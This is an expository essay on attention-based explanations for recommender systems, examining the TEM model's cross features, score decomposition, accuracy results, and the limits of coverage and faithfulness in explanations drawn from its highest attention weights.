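# Explaining recommender scores by the features with highest attention: what such explanations can and cannot account for

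## What does it mean to explain a recommendation by its most attended features?

A recommender system is software that picks, from a large stock of items, the few that a particular person is likely to want. Many such systems print a reason beside each pick, and some take that reason from inside the model. While it computes a recommendation, the model puts a number called an attention weight on each fact about the user and the item, or on each combination of facts. The user then sees the facts with the largest weights. On a travel site the result might read:

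> We suggest The View from the Shard because you are a woman, you are not aged 25 to 34 and you seek peace and quiet, and because it is a sight or landmark tagged "Walk Around".

Both the user and the rule are real. In *TEM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2018) trained a recommender, the tree-enhanced embedding model, on TripAdvisor records of London attractions. They examined its output for one Londoner aged 35 to 49 and gave this rule as the main reason for recommending the Shard to her. The model produces only a string of conditions, and the sentence above is a translation of it.

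### The score and what goes into it

For each pair of a user and an item, a recommender computes a number, the score, and it ranks the items by that number. Much of what it needs is in the record of who chose what. Methods that use this record alone go by the name of collaborative filtering, and matrix factorization is a simple and very successful one. It gives every user and every item an embedding, a learned list of numbers (20 of them in the main experiments with TEM), and computes

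score = b₀ + bᵤ + bᵢ + pᵤ · qᵢ

where b₀ is a baseline for the whole system, bᵤ and bᵢ are adjustments for the user and the item, and pᵤ and qᵢ are their embeddings. The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Take invented embeddings of three entries, (0.8, −0.2, 0.5) for the user and (1.0, 0.5, 0.4) for the item. The products are 0.80, −0.10 and 0.20, which makes 0.90. If the baseline and the adjustments come to 0.60, the score is 1.50. Training consists of nudging all these numbers until pairs that occur in the record tend to score high and other pairs low.

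The collaborative term, which is the product of the two embeddings, is hard to turn into a reason for a recommendation. In the example, most of the 0.90 comes from the first entry of each list, but nothing ties that entry to quietness, height or price. In their survey *Explainable Recommendation*, Zhang and Chen (2020) make the same complaint about such "latent factors" in general, and add that a system can hardly tell people it recommends an item because the item scored higher. From the record alone, a system can still offer "users similar to you loved this" or "this resembles something you liked", but Wang and colleagues thought such reasons too coarse to convince people.

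Side information, meaning the known attributes of users and items, provides better terms for an explanation than their identity numbers do. In the London data, it comprised age band, gender, country, city, level of expertise and travel style for users, and a rating, 89 attributes and 4,635 tags for attractions. Such data can also improve the score, and earlier work had used it mostly for new users and items, which have few records. Wang and colleagues wanted it to supply reasons for recommendations. Their opening example recommends a rose-gold iPhone 7 to a user called Emine, on the grounds that women aged 20 to 25 with a monthly income above $10,000 generally prefer pink Apple products.

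Emine's reason is a cross feature, a combination of conditions that holds only when every condition does. Models need combinations for accuracy as well as for explanation. *Attentional Factorization Machines* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2017) describes a population in which junior bankers earn less than junior engineers, but senior bankers earn more than senior engineers. A model that adds one amount for occupation and another for seniority cannot get both facts right. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten facts about one situation make 45 pairs, not counting triples, and many of those pairs will be irrelevant to a given prediction. Attention is a way to give the irrelevant pairs less weight.

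### Attention weights

The model computes an attention weight for each feature and multiplies the feature's embedding by it before combining the embeddings. *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (Chaudhari, Mithal and colleagues, 2020) traces the mechanism to machine translation in 2015 and compares it to a 1964 statistical estimator that predicts a new case by averaging old ones, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. An attention model learns its weighting rule from data instead of using one chosen by a statistician, as the older method does.

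The computation usually has two steps. A small neural network, which learns together with the rest of the model, first gives each feature a raw score. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into weights: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the sum of them all. With raw scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Cross feature | Raw score | e to that power | Weight |
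|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Sum | | 11.11 | 1.00 |

The weights depend only on the differences between the raw scores, so 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights. A weight of 0.67 is therefore a share of the attention divided among the features present. Unless there is a tie, one feature always has the highest weight, even when none of them has much to do with the outcome. The weights are also always positive, so a weight alone is not enough to tell whether its feature raised or lowered the score. That depends on the feature's contribution, which is the weight times the feature's value to the output, and this value can be negative.

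### How large weights came to count as reasons

Xiao and colleagues were early in reading a recommender's attention weights this way. They started from the factorization machine, an older model that gives each feature an embedding, computes an interaction for every pair of features and counts all the interactions equally. They added an attention weight for each pair, which they read as the pair's importance, and reported an 8.6% relative improvement over the plain factorization machine. They also presented their model as more interpretable than the deep networks they compared it with, because nobody could tell what any one pair contributed in those networks. Zhang and Chen describe later systems that applied the idea to text. One, by Seo and colleagues in 2017, highlights the most attended words in product reviews, and another, by Chen and colleagues in 2018, picks out whole reviews.

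Explaining a recommendation by its most attended features is appealing partly because it takes almost no extra computation. The model already computes the attention weights, so, as Wang and colleagues describe it, one just selects the cross features with the highest scores. These weights can also depend on the particular user and item. An earlier design, which researchers at Facebook had tried, gave each rule one fixed weight for everybody, so two people with the same recorded attributes, looking at items with the same attributes, got identical reasons even if their actual reasons for choosing differed. Attention weights are also easy to display as a heat map, a highlighted phrase or a short ranked list.

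None of this is evidence that the weights are right. The underlying assumption is that the size of a weight tracks how relevant that part of the input is to the prediction, which Chaudhari and colleagues call a hypothesis. Much of the early literature took this more or less for granted. In an early, broad survey, *Deep Learning based Recommender System*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2018) wrote that attention models had generally "eased" the worry about neural recommenders being black boxes, and that the weights gave insight into the models' inner workings and could also serve as explanations for users.

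Two years later, after a dispute over attention in language models, Zhang and Chen called the fidelity of explanations from deep models an important and less explored question on which researchers disagreed, and left it open. The practice continued anyway. Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation*, note that researchers have widely used attention weights as a stand-in for the importance of each earlier choice in models that predict a user's next choice from the sequence of earlier ones.

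### Convincing explanations and true ones

An explanation is plausible if it looks convincing to a person, and faithful if it reflects what the model's prediction depends on. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large AI models, makes much the same distinction, and under its definition an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is correct. Conversely, a faithful explanation of a bad model may seem absurd to everyone, but an engineer looking for a fault would want that explanation.

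The two are easy to confuse in practice. Wang and colleagues justified the reasons for recommending the Shard by showing that the aspects named in the top rules came up frequently in the user's past visits. This check is sensible, but it supports only the plausibility of the reasons, which would fit the user just as well if the model had reached its score mainly through the collaborative term. Explanations written as free text can be even further removed from how the model works. *FIRE* (2025) collects examples from several systems that write them, including "this is a great movie", which is fluent but doesn't explain how the model arrived at the recommendation.

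Faithfulness is harder to measure than this definition suggests. For most models, researchers have to rely on indirect tests (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026), and these tests rest on different assumptions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that established criteria can rank the same explanations differently. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the word "why", because a person who asks why a site recommended the Shard could mean any of three things.

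Explaining why an item received its score means breaking the score into parts. This is feasible for TEM because its score is a sum, and anyone who has the trained model can read off each term.

Zhang and Chen mention the question of why one item is ranked above another separately from the question of why an item got a good prediction, and the answers can be completely different. Suppose the Shard scores 1.5 and the London Eye 1.1, and the rule about quiet-seeking women adds 0.4 to both. The rule accounts for more than a quarter of the Shard's score but none of its lead. Since a recommender ranks items, users are often asking about the lead.

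*What would change the result?* Subtracting a feature's contribution does not always give the score without that feature, because softmax redistributes its weight among the others. Suppose the cross features A, B and C from the table have values of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3. Their contributions are then 0.40, 0.22 and 0.03, which add up to 0.65. Subtracting A's contribution, the largest, would leave 0.25. But if A is removed and the other raw scores stay the same, B and C get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the total rises to 0.74.

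Tests of faithfulness mostly address this last question. Pandey and colleagues hide a user's past choices in groups, sorted by their supposed importance, and measure how far the predicted probability falls for each group. If the importance scores are faithful, hiding the top group should cause the largest fall. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns language models' explanations of their own answers, sets a more general standard, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. An observer who knew only that A had the largest weight would have wrongly predicted a drop.

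Explanations by highest attention raise three doubts. The most obvious is about coverage, the share of a score, or of the difference between two scores, that the shown features account for. TEM's score includes a collaborative term and other terms that never receive an attention weight. In its main experiments, 500 rules applied to every user-item pair, and an explanation names only a few of them. The second doubt is about what the feature combinations mean. A woman in her forties may well wonder what not being aged 25 to 34 has to do with a view over London, and whether the rule describes her own taste or only a pattern among people with similar profiles. The third is about faithfulness, or whether the prediction depends most on the features with the largest weights.

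## How does a model compute attention weights and pick the features it shows?

Whether these doubts are justified depends on details of the computation, and TEM is small enough to follow in full. It combines two older kinds of model. A set of decision trees first turns the attributes of a user and an item into cross features. An embedding model with attention then computes a score from those cross features and the identities of the user and the item.

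### From attributes to leaves

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of tests, each on one attribute. A test either compares a number with a threshold, such as an expert level of 4, or checks whether a category has a particular value, such as France for the country. The outcome determines the next test, and the path ends at a leaf. A case reaches a leaf only by meeting every condition on its path, so each leaf stands for a combination of conditions, called a cross feature. Wang and colleagues draw a tree for restaurants in which one leaf holds the user-restaurant pairs where the user is under 18, the user's country is not France and the restaurant has the tag "French".

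Each leaf normally also has a value, the tree's prediction for every case that reaches it. One tree is usually too crude for real data, so gradient boosting builds many trees in succession, fitting each new one to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. Its prediction is the sum of one leaf value per tree. Luzio (2026) points out in *Leaf Values as Coordinates* that when two cases reach the same leaf of a tree, that tree adds the same amount to both predictions, so any difference between the predictions comes entirely from trees where the cases reach different leaves.

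TEM keeps the leaves and discards their values. Its main experiments use 500 trees, so each user-item pair lands in 500 leaves, and the model passes the 500 corresponding rules to its second half. The trees are at most six tests deep. *A Survey on Accuracy-oriented Neural Recommendation* (2021) notes that this depth caps the number of features a rule can combine. The depth also limits each tree to 64 leaves, so the whole model can contain up to 32,000 rules.

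TEM's trees use only side information, not user or item IDs. A test on an ID singles out one user or one item, and a tree cannot generalize to user-item combinations missing from its training data. Without IDs, two Londoners with the same recorded profile reach the same 500 leaves for the same attraction, so any difference between TEM's explanations for them must come from the attention weights.

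The Facebook design, which Wang and colleagues call GBDT+LR, had already used the leaves of boosted trees as features. In it, a logistic regression learns one number for each leaf and adds up the numbers of the active leaves. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reports that the combination outperformed both trees alone and logistic regression alone by more than 3%. TEM replaces the single number per leaf with an embedding and a weight.

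### From leaves to attention weights

Each leaf's embedding is a list of 20 numbers, the same length as the user and item embeddings. Leaves that often occur together may end up with similar embeddings, which helps with rules that have few examples.

For the weights, the obvious idea is to learn one for every combination of user, item and leaf. Wang and colleagues considered this and rejected it. With 16,315 users, 953 attractions and up to 32,000 leaves, the London data would need about 500 billion weights. Worse, training could not set the weights for a user and an item that had never occurred together, and those are the pairs a recommender has to score. They used a small neural network instead, the attention network, which computes the weight from the three embeddings:

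1. Multiply the user's and the item's embeddings entry by entry, without adding up the products. This gives 20 numbers.
2. Append the 20 numbers of the leaf's embedding.
3. Compute 20 different weighted sums of these 40 numbers, add a constant to each sum and replace any negative result with zero.
4. Compute one weighted sum of the 20 results. This is the leaf's raw score.
5. Do the same for the other active leaves, and turn the raw scores into weights with softmax.

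In symbols, the raw score of leaf l is

raw scoreₗ = h · ReLU(W[pᵤ ⊙ qᵢ, vₗ] + c)

where pᵤ and qᵢ are the embeddings of the user and the item, vₗ is the embedding of the leaf, ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W is a table of 20 by 40 learned numbers, and c and h are learned lists of 20. The network thus has only 840 numbers of its own, and it uses the same ones for every user, item and leaf.

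Half of the attention network's input is the product of the user and item embeddings. The top rule contains ordinary attributes such as age and travel style, but the model chose it from 500 rules partly on the basis of embedding values that nobody can put into words. Wang and colleagues' description of the attention network as easy to interpret is fair for its output, which is one number per rule, but much less so for how the network computes that number.

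The published formula for the softmax step probably contains a slip in notation. Softmax should divide by a sum over whatever shares the attention, which here means the active leaves of one pair. Xiao and colleagues, on whose attention design TEM builds, sum over the feature pairs within a single case, but Wang and colleagues sum over training instances. Taken literally, this would make the weights of one rule add up to 1 across the whole training set, which for London has nearly half a million examples, counting negative ones. The weights of the rules that apply to one pair could then add up to almost anything. The example below assumes that they add up to 1.

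### The four parts of the score

TEM's score is a sum of four parts:

score = b₀ + Σ bₜxₜ + r₁ · (pᵤ ⊙ qᵢ) + r₂ · e

| Part | Formula | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | b₀ | One constant for the whole system |
| Linear terms | Σ bₜxₜ | A fixed amount bₜ for each attribute t that the user or the item has |
| Collaborative term | r₁ · (pᵤ ⊙ qᵢ) | The entry-by-entry product of the two embeddings, weighted by r₁ |
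| Cross-feature term | r₂ · e | A single list e that combines the embeddings of the active leaves, weighted by r₂ |

Here xₜ is 1 if attribute t is present and 0 otherwise, and r₁ and r₂ are learned lists of 20 numbers. If every entry of r₁ were 1, the collaborative term would be the same as in matrix factorization. The linear terms cover single attributes. The London data have 3,230 attributes for users and 4,731 for attractions.

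The embeddings of 500 leaves have to become one list before they enter the sum. Machine learning researchers call this step pooling, and TEM comes in two versions that pool differently. The average version multiplies each active leaf's embedding by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the number of active leaves:

e = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₅₀₀v₅₀₀) / 500

The cross-feature term then splits exactly into one contribution per leaf. Wang and colleagues give this contribution as wₗ × (r₂ · vₗ), without the division by 500. The omission doesn't affect comparisons between leaves, but it makes a leaf look 500 times as important as it is when compared with the collaborative term. Since every pair has the same number of active leaves, r₂ includes the division from here on. A leaf's contribution is then its weight times its output value, r₂ · vₗ.

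Training fixes one output value for each leaf, much as in GBDT+LR, and that value is the same for all users and items. Only the attention weight varies between user-item pairs. Because softmax weights are always positive, a rule that raises the score of one pair raises the score of every pair to which it applies. TEM can change how much a rule counts for a particular user, but not whether it raises or lowers the score. TEM also lacks the convenient property that Luzio describes for plain boosted trees, because two attractions can share a leaf and still get different amounts from it. Shared leaves can therefore be part of the reason why one attraction ranks above the other.

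Wang and colleagues left out hidden layers between the embeddings and the score because these layers would have made it impossible to read off such contributions. They acknowledge that hidden layers make existing models more accurate.

An invented example with three active leaves instead of 500 shows the arithmetic. For one user and an item A:

| Leaf | Weight | Output value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
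| 1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.70 |

Adding the other three parts gives the score of A. A second item, B, has the same intercept and the same linear part but a much smaller collaborative term:

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Linear terms | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Collaborative term | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Cross-feature term | 0.7 | 1.1 |
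| Score | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The recommender therefore ranks A above B.

### Picking the features to show

With average pooling, TEM ranks the active leaves by attention weight alone and shows the rules of the top few. For item A, it shows the rules of leaf 1 and then leaf 2. Wang and colleagues do not fix how many rules to show, and their discussion of the Shard uses three in one place and two in another.

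This procedure does not work for the other version of TEM, which uses max pooling. It also multiplies each leaf's embedding by its weight, but then it goes through the list position by position and keeps only the largest number it finds in each. Take three leaves with embeddings of two entries:

| Leaf | Weight | Embedding | Weight × embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.10, 0.20) |
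| Q | 0.3 | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.30, 0.15) |
| R | 0.2 | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.10, 0.30) |
| Largest | | | (0.30, 0.30) |

The first entry of the result comes from Q and the second from R, so none of leaf P's embedding reaches the score, even though P has the highest weight. An explanation that named P would cite a rule whose embedding the model had dropped.

Explaining a score from the max version therefore requires tracing which leaf supplied each entry. An embedding of 20 entries can draw on at most 20 leaves, so at least 480 of the 500 active rules supply no entry. Wang and colleagues describe this as a kind of feature selection and recommend showing the leaves that contribute most during pooling. They do not say how to measure a leaf's contribution, but the natural way is to multiply each surviving entry by the matching entry of r₂ and add up the products for each leaf. These sums again split the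 cross-feature term exactly. They do not show what the score would be without a given leaf, because removing it would change the softmax weights and let the next-largest entry fill each position it had supplied.

### Training and accuracy

Wang and colleagues trained TEM on two sets of TripAdvisor records, one of tourist attractions in London and one of restaurants in New York. After they had removed users and items with fewer than five ratings, these were the sizes:

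| | London attractions | New York restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 16,315 | 15,232 |
| Items | 953 | 6,258 |
| Recorded interactions | 136,978 | 129,964 |

The data used for TEM records each rating only as an interaction between the user and the item, so a very negative review counts as much as a very positive one. A high TEM score therefore predicts that someone will go to a place and rate it. It does not predict whether they will like it, even though the explanations refer to what users prefer.

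For training, the model converts the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which gives 0.77 for item A and 0.60 for item B. The log loss is larger when the model gave less probability to what happened. For A, the loss is 0.26 if the user visited it and 1.46 if she did not. The records contain no refusals, so for each item the user had rated, Wang and colleagues added four random items she had not rated as negative examples.

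Wang and colleagues first fit the trees to the whole training set, then keep them fixed while training the embeddings, the attention network and the remaining parameters. Both stages minimize log loss. This order affects the explanations because the trees are built before the collaborative term is added. Their rules are the ones that helped predict visits from attributes alone, and may capture some of the same information as the user and item embeddings trained later. Wang and colleagues list training both parts together as future work.

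To test the model, they held out the latest 20% of each user's interactions. They mixed each held-out item with 50 random items the user had not rated, and the model scored all 51. They report log loss and ndcg@5, a measure of ranking. Each list has one correct item, so ndcg@5 is 1 if that item comes first, 0.63 if second, 0.39 if fifth and 0 if lower than fifth.

| Method | London log loss | New York log loss | London ndcg@5 | New York ndcg@5 |
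|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.1251 | 0.1916 | 0.6785 | 0.3943 |
| GBDT+LR | 0.1139 | 0.1914 | 0.6790 | 0.3997 |
| FM | 0.0939 | 0.1517 | 0.6809 | 0.4018 |
| NFM | 0.0892 | 0.1471 | 0.6812 | 0.4020 |
| TEM, average | 0.0818 | 0.1235 | 0.6821 | 0.4019 |
| TEM, max | 0.0791 | 0.1192 | 0.6828 | 0.4038 |

The neural factorization machine (NFM) adds a hidden layer to the factorization machine (FM). On log loss, where lower is better, the max version of TEM improves on NFM by 11% in London and 19% in New York. On ranking, the two differ by at most 0.0018, and in New York the average version is slightly behind NFM. Both results are possible because 50 of the 51 items in each test are negatives, and a model can lower its log loss by giving them even smaller probabilities without changing the order of the list. Wang and colleagues suspect that TEM generalizes poorly to combinations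 of attributes that are absent from the training data.

Even GBDT+LR trails the best version of TEM by only 0.004 on ndcg@5 in each city. On this measure, personal weights on the rules, combined with the other differences between the two models, seem to have done little for the ranking. The cross features were more clearly useful, since TEM's predictions got worse when Wang and colleagues fed it the raw attributes instead of the leaves.

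These differences in ndcg@5 are small enough to be hard to interpret, and the test design gives reason to doubt that they are reliable. In *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)* (2021), Krichene and Rendle showed that ranking against a small random sample can reverse the order of recommenders, however often the test is repeated. In their example with 10,000 items, one recommender has an ndcg of 0.208 on the full list and another has 0.150. Against 99 random items, the first scores 0.460 and the second 0.724. This can happen because a small sample hides bad rankings. A restaurant that a model ranks 500th out of 6,258 will on average have only four of 50 random restaurants above it, so it will appear to rank about fifth. The table supports the claim that TEM predicts about as well as NFM on these data, and better on log loss, but it doesn't show which model would put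 better items at the top of a real list.

TEM's results also have little outside confirmation. Shulman and Wolf (2019) implemented TEM for a comparison on movie and joke ratings in *Meta Decision Trees for Explainable Recommendation Systems*, but it "failed to produce reasonable results" despite considerable effort. They suspected that TEM needs many attributes, which the TripAdvisor records have and theirs did not. This is plausible, but the reimplementation may also have failed because the published description omits some detail. Wang provides both TripAdvisor datasets on TEM's project page but offers the code only on request.

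### The case study

Wang and colleagues give much less evidence for the explanations than for the predictions. They took one user from the London data, the woman to whom the model recommended the Shard, and picked five attractions at random from her held-out visits: the Shard, the National Theatre, the London Eye, the Camden Street Art Tours and the Royal Opera House. They then sampled five cross features and drew one heat map of the attention weights and another of the contributions, each with a row for each attraction and a column for each cross feature. They used the average version of TEM, although the max version had predicted slightly better.

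They found the two heat maps "generally consistent" and took this as grounds for using the weights to explain recommendations. They give no figure for the agreement. Each heat map has 25 cells, but the five attractions together have 2,500 active rules, so even perfect agreement would cover only 1% of the weights for a single user. In the only other case study, which concerns a second user, they change the recommendations by editing the weights.

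The top rule for the Shard has a reported weight of 1, and another has 0.33. If softmax divides the attention among the rules of one pair, these weights cannot occur together, because a weight of 1 leaves nothing for other rules. Wang and colleagues may have rescaled the weights for the figure so that the largest became 1. In that case, the second rule has a third as much attention as the top one, but the actual share of either is unknown. If attention were spread evenly over 500 rules, each would get 0.002. A rule could get ten times that much and stand out in the heat map as by far the most important, but still receive only 2% of the attention.

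Nobody in the study rated the explanations, and no experiment tested how removing a rule changed the score. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues list how to evaluate explanation quality as a question for future work.

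## How much of the predicted score do the shown features account for?

TEM's explanations show the rules with the most attention, which all belong to the cross-feature term, one of the four parts of the score. They leave out the intercept, the linear terms and the collaborative term, as well as most of the cross-feature term. If a site shows three of the 500 rules that apply, and the other 497 contribute an average of 0.001 each, the hidden rules would add about 0.5 to the score.

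Wang and colleagues nevertheless call the whole prediction process "fully transparent and self-explainable". They have a reasonable case, because the score is a plain sum and anyone with the trained model can compute every part of it.

But this is a claim about the model, and users see only the explanation. An engineer can find out that the collaborative term adds 1.4 to the score of item A, the top-ranked item in the invented example above, but not what the 1.4 means in terms of attributes. Users don't learn that the term exists. A site could more easily show the linear terms, because they refer to ordinary attributes such as an age band or a tag, but TEM's procedure leaves them out.

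Shulman and Wolf made this criticism a year after TEM appeared. They noted that its explanations "pertain to only a part of the score" but did not say how large a part.

### Three percentages for one leaf

Coverage looks like something one could state as a percentage. Item A has a score of 1.2, and its leaf 2 contributes 0.60. The other contributions are −0.30 and 0.40 from leaves 1 and 3, 0.3 from the linear terms, 1.4 from the collaborative term and −1.2 from the intercept. There are at least three defensible ways to state the share of leaf 2:

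| What counts as the whole | Size of the whole | Share of leaf 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The net score | 1.2 | 50% |
| All contributions without their signs, leaving out the intercept | 3.0 | 20% |
| All contributions without their signs, including the intercept | 4.2 | 14% |

Some contributions are negative, so percentages of the net score are not shares in the usual sense, even though they add up to 100. For item A, the collaborative term accounts for 117% of the net score and the intercept for −100%. Similarly, if a shop takes in 1,000 pounds and spends 900, there is no sensible way to say what percentage of its 100-pound profit came from selling 300 pounds' worth of bread. The percentages can also become very large when the score is close to zero.

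Dropping the signs keeps every share between 0 and 100%, but a rule that lowers an item's score then increases the coverage of an explanation meant to show why the site recommended the item. The shares also depend on how finely one divides the score. If the linear part of 0.3 consists of 0.8 for one attribute and −0.5 for another, counting them separately raises the whole from 3.0 to 4.0 and lowers the share of leaf 2 from 20% to 15%, although the prediction is the same.

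Whether to include the intercept is also debatable, since its size depends partly on how the researchers set up the training. TEM was trained on four random unvisited items for every recorded visit, so one in five training examples was positive. Given how TEM converts scores into probabilities, this base rate corresponds to a score of about −1.39, the natural logarithm of 1/4. With one random item per visit, the corresponding score would be 0, so retraining on such data should raise all scores by roughly 1.39 and barely change the order of the items. Item A would then score about 2.6, and leaf 2's share of the net score would drop from 50% to 23%.

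These difficulties also arise with trained models. Xiao and colleagues published the weights and values behind three predictions of their attentional factorization machine, which predicted whether a user would apply a certain tag to a film. The model had three pairs of features to attend to. Multiplying each weight by its value gives the contributions:

| Example | User and film | User and tag | Film and tag | Prediction | Film and tag, share of prediction | Film and tag, share without signs |
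|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.62 | −0.72 | 1.73 | 0.39 | 443% | 57% |
| 2 | −0.62 | −0.20 | 1.39 | 0.56 | 249% | 63% |
| 3 | −0.46 | −0.37 | 1.73 | 0.89 | 195% | 68% |

The contributions add up to slightly more than the predictions, probably because the published figures are rounded. By the first measure, the pair of film and tag matters most in example 1 and least in example 3, but by the second it is the other way round. The choice of measure can therefore reverse which of two predictions looks better explained.

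Xiao and colleagues' table has one advantage over a TEM explanation. Their model gives the pair of user and film, which is a collaborative term, an attention weight like the other pairs, so a reader can see that the pair lowered all three predictions.

### Why A ranks above B

Item A's predicted score is 0.8 higher than item B's. The intercept and the linear terms are the same for both items. The collaborative term raises A's score by 1.2 relative to B's, and the cross-feature term lowers it by 0.4.

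The shown features can't explain why A ranks above B, because all the rules together would put B first. Without the collaborative term, B would lead, with 0.2 against −0.2. Without the cross-feature term, A would lead by more than it does now, with 0.5 against −0.7. Even if a site showed every one of A's rules with its exact contribution, a user who took them as the reason for the ranking would be wrong.

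Comparing two items removes some of the arbitrariness. The intercept and the linear terms for the user's attributes always cancel, because they add the same amount to every item's score. The linear terms for the items' attributes generally don't cancel (they happen to be equal in the example), but they are the same for all users, so they can't explain why an attraction suits one person in particular. Any difference that is specific to the user must come from the collaborative term or the cross-feature term.

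The choice of comparison item remains open. A could be compared with B, with the first item that didn't make the page, or with an average candidate. If the average candidate had a cross-feature term of 0.1, the rules would favour A over it by 0.6, and they would be a fair part of the answer to why A appeared at all. An explanation should therefore specify which comparison it uses.

More general methods of dividing credit have a similar problem. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a total among the players who produced it, and researchers often use it to divide a model's output among the features. *RankSHAP* (2024) points out that the classical version does not apply directly to rankings, because a ranking is an order, not a single number. For two items in an additive model, the difference between their scores is a usable substitute, but it does not explain a whole list.

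### Where the weights come from

Attributes explain less of the score than we have assumed so far. We counted the whole cross-feature term as explained by them, but TEM computes the attention weights partly from the user and item embeddings.

Suppose a second user has exactly the same recorded profile as the first, and so reaches the same three leaves for item A. Her embedding is different, however, because she has visited different places, and the attention network gives her different weights:

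| Leaf | Output value | Weight, first user | Contribution | Weight, second user | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.30 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 2.40 |
| Sum | | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 2.95 |

TEM would give the first user the rule of leaf 1 as the main reason and the second user the rule of leaf 3, although both rules are true of both women. Their cross-feature terms differ by 2.25. This difference comes entirely from the embeddings, but a simple coverage calculation would count it as explained by attributes.

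One could separate the two influences by computing the term with equal weights on all three leaves. This gives 1.83 for both users, a value that depends only on the attributes of the users and the item. The personal weights then subtract 1.13 for the first user and add 1.12 for the second. The average weights of all users with that profile might be a better baseline than equal weights, but either would show how much of the "explained" part the attributes do not explain.

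Wang and colleagues wanted people with the same profile to be able to get different reasons. This makes some sense, because a user's embedding reflects what she has visited, so the weights may well pick out the rules that matter to her. But "because you are a woman who seeks peace and quiet" is then an incomplete reason, since the other woman who seeks peace and quiet got a different reason. A full account would also have to mention past visits.

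*From Intrinsic to Counterfactual* (2021) presents a recommender that resembles TEM in this respect. The model, which the paper calls a white box, learns from the words in reviews. It computes each user's attention to the words from an embedding of the user's ID, then combines the attended words with the user and item embeddings to predict the score. The ID embeddings thus help choose the words and also affect the score directly.

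### One attribute in several places

Even an attribute that the explanation mentions may have most of its effect through other parts of the model. When TEM recommended the Shard to a Londoner, for example, her age band had its own linear term and also mattered for four of the five rules in the published case study. Two of those rules require users to be 35 to 49, one excludes those aged 25 to 34, and another excludes those aged 50 to 64. Neither the linear term nor any of these rules gives the effect of her age on the score. To find that effect, one would have to change her age in the data, see which leaves she then reaches, and recompute the weights and the score.

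The split of an effect between the linear terms and the leaves can be largely arbitrary. Suppose the tag "Walk Around" raises a score by 0.5 in total. The model might assign 0.2 to the linear term and 0.3 to leaves that require the tag. The split could also be 0.5 and 0, or −0.1 and 0.6. All three splits give the same score, but an explanation that shows only rules would attribute 0.3, 0 or 0.6 to them.

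Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, showed how far this can go. They drew up four additive models of the same two yes-or-no variables. Judging by the separate effects, the models contradict each other, yet they give identical outputs. Their remedy is to count as the effect of a combination only what no smaller set of variables can represent. For two variables, the procedure is:

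1. Put the effects of the combination in a table, with the values of one variable as rows and those of the other as columns.
2. Subtract the average of each row from that row, and add it to the separate effect of the row's value.
3. Do the same for the columns.
4. Repeat until all the averages are zero.

The method doesn't change the model's predictions. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes the same method for tree models, starting with the largest combinations of variables and working down to single variables and then the intercept. The averages have to reflect how common each combination of values is, so the same model can have different "pure" effects in two populations. When Lengerich and colleagues applied the method to models trained on real data, some effects contradicted those they had read from the models before applying it.

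TEM has somewhat less of this freedom than a model with fixed leaf values. A tag's linear term is the same for everyone, but a leaf's contribution changes with its attention weight, so moving a constant amount from one to the other changes some scores. The remedy therefore does not apply directly to TEM.

The overlap with the collaborative term is probably more serious. A user's profile is the same in all of that user's records, and an attraction's tags are the same in all of its records. One entry of the user embeddings could therefore come to mark women who seek peace and quiet, and the matching entry of the item embeddings could mark attractions tagged "Walk Around". The product of the two would affect the score as a rule would, but in the part that TEM never explains. Training rewards accurate predictions, and these depend little on which part of the score contains an effect, so two training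 runs could produce nearly the same scores with quite different coverage. A low figure would then show only that this particular model had stored the attributes' influence elsewhere, not that attributes matter little to people's choices.

### Has anyone measured the shares?

Apparently nobody has measured how much of TEM's predicted score the shown features account for. Wang and colleagues' case study gives the contributions of five rules, but not the total scores of the attractions or the size of the collaborative term. Their comparison of methods also omits plain matrix factorization, which would have shown how well one can predict visits from the record alone. In *The FacT*, Tao, Jia and colleagues (2019) criticize TEM for using the rules only as input to the embedding model, and so learning the trees and the embeddings in isolation from each other, but they do not measure the parts of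 the score either.

Someone with a trained TEM could easily compute the four parts for every pair in the test set and report the typical size of each, and how often the collaborative term alone decides which of two items comes first. But Wang has not published the code, so an outsider would first have to rebuild the model. Shulman and Wolf tried this and failed.

*Explainable Recommendation Systems by Generalized Additive Models with Manifest and Latent Interactions* (Guo, Su and colleagues, 2020) does report such a figure for a different additive recommender. The part without a stated meaning accounted for 41.48% of the variation in the model's predictions of university admissions. TEM uses different data and a different training procedure, so this number can't be applied to it, but it shows that the unexplained part can be large even in a model designed to be interpretable.

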